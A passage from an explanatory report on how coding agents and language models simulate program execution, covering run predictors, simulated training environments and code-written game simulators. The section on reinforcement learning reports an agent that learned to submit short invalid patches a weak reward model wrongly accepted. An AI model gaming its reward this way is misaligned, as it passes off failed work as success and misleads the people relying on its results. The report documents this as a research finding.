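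*World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair*, also from 2026, applied the Code World Model to patches from real projects. An agent proposed patches to speed up slow Python code and ranked them using simulated runs. On a dataset of 12,847 real optimisations, it ranked the best patch first 77.8% of the time and cut the cost of running tests by 72.1%. The simulated and real test results agreed in 91.7% of cases, and 4.9% of approved patches actually failed (the false discovery rate).

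That low rate probably depends on most of the patches being good. If the simulator is equally accurate on good and bad patches, the two figures imply that about 64% of the patches passed. If only 20% had passed, as in the worked example, 27% of the patches approved by the same simulator would have been bad. The paper recommends using simulation alongside selective real tests.

A predictor can also learn from the tests an agent does run. In *RSI-Anything* (2026), a model chose among four candidate repairs in each of up to three rounds. The final programs passed all hidden tests for 29.2% of problems when the predictor stayed fixed and 31.2% when it was updated with the real results.

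### When a run takes hours

Machine-learning experiments are a better case for prediction, because running one program can mean training a model. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks on which a run can take up to nine hours. They gave language models two programs and a report on the data, and asked which program would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. When DeepSeek ranked a longer list, it put the best program first only 31.1% of the time.

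An agent that used even this weak predictor to discard unpromising programs before running the rest explored 3.2 times as many ideas as one that ran everything. It also reached good solutions six times faster, and its final results were 6% better.

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *MLE-World* and let the agent skip some runs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict a program's terminal output, including error messages and scores. The predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general model they tested. The model also gives a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to the most likely outcome, such as a particular type of crash.

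The agent runs a program for real if the confidence is below a threshold. Ko and colleagues set the threshold according to what a run would cost:

- A failing program usually crashes within seconds, and the crash gives the exact error message. The agent skips the run only if confidence in the failure is at least 0.56 or 0.83, depending on the search method.
- A working program trains to the end, which can take hours. The agent skips the run if confidence is at least 0.50.
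- The agent never runs a program that the model expects to exceed the time limit.
- The agent always runs a program with the best predicted score so far, because it may become the final submission.

These rules cut real running time by 30% to 40% across five search methods, with little change in solution quality. For one method, Ko and colleagues also compared the rules with skipping runs at random. The rules took 19% less running time to reach a similar result, so the confidence scores helped pick the right runs to skip.

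The savings exclude the training of the predictor, which needed about half a million earlier runs. They also depend on the tasks being familiar. On three tasks left out of training, the predictions matched only 53.3% of the time. The model was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, and each one it misses leads to a full run. Running time is hard to predict in ordinary software too. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* tested how well models predict test outcomes, memory use and running time in real repositories, and even leading models performed only modestly.

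### Training agents without running code

Training a coding agent takes many thousands of runs. Each software repository needs its own versions of other software, which developers usually package with Docker. Building and storing these packages is expensive, and many repositories never run successfully. Several groups have therefore replaced the real environment with a language model. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), for example, uses one to train agents that work with various tools.

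*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a real computer and two language models. The computer carries out exact operations that take little compute, such as opening and editing files. When the agent runs code, one language model predicts the output. When the agent submits a patch, the other predicts the test results and determines whether the agent earns a reward. Both models are given the correct patch, which the agent is not, so their task is easier than predicting a run from the code alone.

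Sun and colleagues measured the harm from wrong simulated outputs by having the same agent fix bugs with real and with simulated feedback, then checking its patches with real tests. The agent fixed 68.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with real feedback and 60.2% with feedback from the best simulator.

Simulator errors did no measurable harm when the researchers trained models on the agents' recorded work. A model trained on 5,700 examples from the simulated environment fixed 52.2% of 500 bugs, and one trained on the same number from real environments fixed 51.4%, a difference of four bugs. One misleading output may stop an agent from fixing a bug, but a few among thousands of training examples won't necessarily change what a model learns.

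Reinforcement learning is riskier, because it rewards the agent for anything that the simulator accepts. The best reward model judged patches correctly 77.0% of the time, and about 22% of the patches it approved were wrong. Training with a smaller reward model that reasoned before each judgment still raised the agent's score from 52.0% to 55.0%. But when the reward model judged patches without reasoning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model wrongly accepted. Independent errors would partly average out over many attempts, but the agent's training searched for errors and reinforced the patches that exploited them. The chess attack by Balogh and Jelasity similarly searched for positions that a model handled badly.

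Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best of eight attempts at each bug, which raised the score from 55.0% to 68.2%. If the reward model was given the correct patch in this test too, the gain wouldn't carry over to new bugs, which don't have a correct patch yet.

Errors can also build up within one simulated session. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes "silent state drift", in which the simulator's account of the environment gradually stops matching what the agent has done. The agent may then be rewarded for the wrong actions, with no error message to reveal the problem.

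### Writing the simulator as code

A language model can write the transition function as a program for a computer to run, instead of predicting every step itself. This is useful when the rules exist only in words, as in a game's rulebook. An ordinary program doesn't need a simulator like this, because its own code already defines what it does. Researchers call simulators written this way "code world models", but they work differently from Meta's Code World Model.

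In 2024, Dainese, Merler and colleagues, in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, tested the method on 18 simulated environments, from simple control tasks to walking robots:

1. The language model receives a written description of the environment and writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward, and whether the episode has ended.
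2. A computer checks the function against recorded examples, typically from ten short episodes.
3. The language model then extends part of the program, fixes a crash, or corrects a wrong prediction. A search algorithm decides which version to work on next, favouring versions with high scores but also trying neglected ones.
4. When a version predicts every example correctly, or the budget runs out, a planning algorithm uses the best version to choose actions.

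Simulators written by GPT-4 Turbo were 91% accurate in environments with a fixed list of actions. A planner using them scored 0.81, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true simulator. In environments with continuous actions, mostly physics simulations, accuracy was 40% and the planner scored 0.26. The planner often failed because the simulator was wrong about when an episode ended, which the recorded examples rarely showed. In a separate game about fighting monsters, the planner scored 0.31 with a simulator that was 71% accurate and 1.00 with a perfect one.

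Running the code was also ten thousand to a million times faster than predicting each next state with a language model. This speed matters because a planner may need thousands of predictions to choose one action.

Google DeepMind extended the method to two-player games, including games with hidden cards. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used these steps:

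1. The system records five games of random play.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the recorded games, then writes code for the legal moves, the next state, the rewards and what each player can see.
3. Every recorded move becomes a test. Gemini receives the errors from failed tests and revises the code until everything passes or it has used up its budget.
4. For games with hidden information, Gemini also writes a function that proposes hidden events consistent with what a player has seen.
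5. Before each move, a planner simulates 1,000 continuations with the finished code.

The system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as a planner using the game's true code. Gin rummy was the main failure. After 500 calls to Gemini, the system's code for the game still got about a quarter of new transitions wrong, probably because the scoring is complicated. The system still did well against Gemini, but mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

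Illegal moves were so common that the team also tried a simpler remedy, AutoHarness, in which the written code only checks whether a move is legal. The language model chooses the move and tries again if the code rejects it. Carter Wendelken of DeepMind describes AutoHarness in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026).

### A wrong rule instead of a random slip

A language model that predicts each state may get a sum right on one step and wrong on the next. A deterministic simulator written as code avoids this inconsistency because it always gives the same answer for the same state and action. But if a rule in the code is wrong or missing, the simulator is wrong every time that rule matters.

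*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how such an error can survive testing. In a small board game, a tiebreak rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A written simulator without the rule passed all its tests on random games and was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited. Yet a planner without the rule scored 40.4% against one with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both used the true rules.

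If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, the chance that N of them never do is (1 − r)ᴺ. For r = 0.025, the chance that no game triggers the rule is 88% with five games, 60% with twenty, and 8% with a hundred. Multiplying this chance by the harm the missing rule does in play gives the expected harm from relying on the tests. More examples don't necessarily help a model find the missing rule. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, GPT-5-series models coded the rules they were given correctly but never worked out the missing one, even from examples that showed its effects, and completing the written rules worked better.

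An error is easier to fix in code than in a language model's weights, because a person can read the code and see what is wrong, such as a missing tiebreak rule. *PatchWorld* (2026) automates the repair by showing a language model up to 16 wrong predictions and asking for a corrected program. It accepts the new program only if it also does better on a wider set of recorded examples, which guards against programs that fix the displayed cases but break others.

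### What an agent's success shows

Most coding agents can simply run the program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and it consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, supervised Claude as it translated the code into Rust in 11 days. Much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. *8th July 2026* (Willison, 2026) highlights the project's trial runs and "adversarial review", in which reviewers look for faults in the new code. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes the translation as mechanical and driven by Bun's existing tests.

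The port is weak evidence of internal simulation because Claude could find out what the new code did by compiling and testing it. The same is true of any success by an agent that can run code. Suppose one model gets each change right 80% of the time and another 50% of the time, attempts are independent, and the tests catch every mistake. The better model will have a working change within three attempts 99.2% of the time, and the weaker one will match that rate within seven. The finished software may look the same even though the weaker model needed more runs.

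An agent's record of failed runs would reveal more about its ability to simulate programs than the finished program would, but a run can also fail because of a typing error that has nothing to do with simulation. A more direct test would be to have the agent predict the result before each run, then compare the prediction with the actual result. The agent could still use the actual result to continue its work, so it would not have to rely on its predictions.
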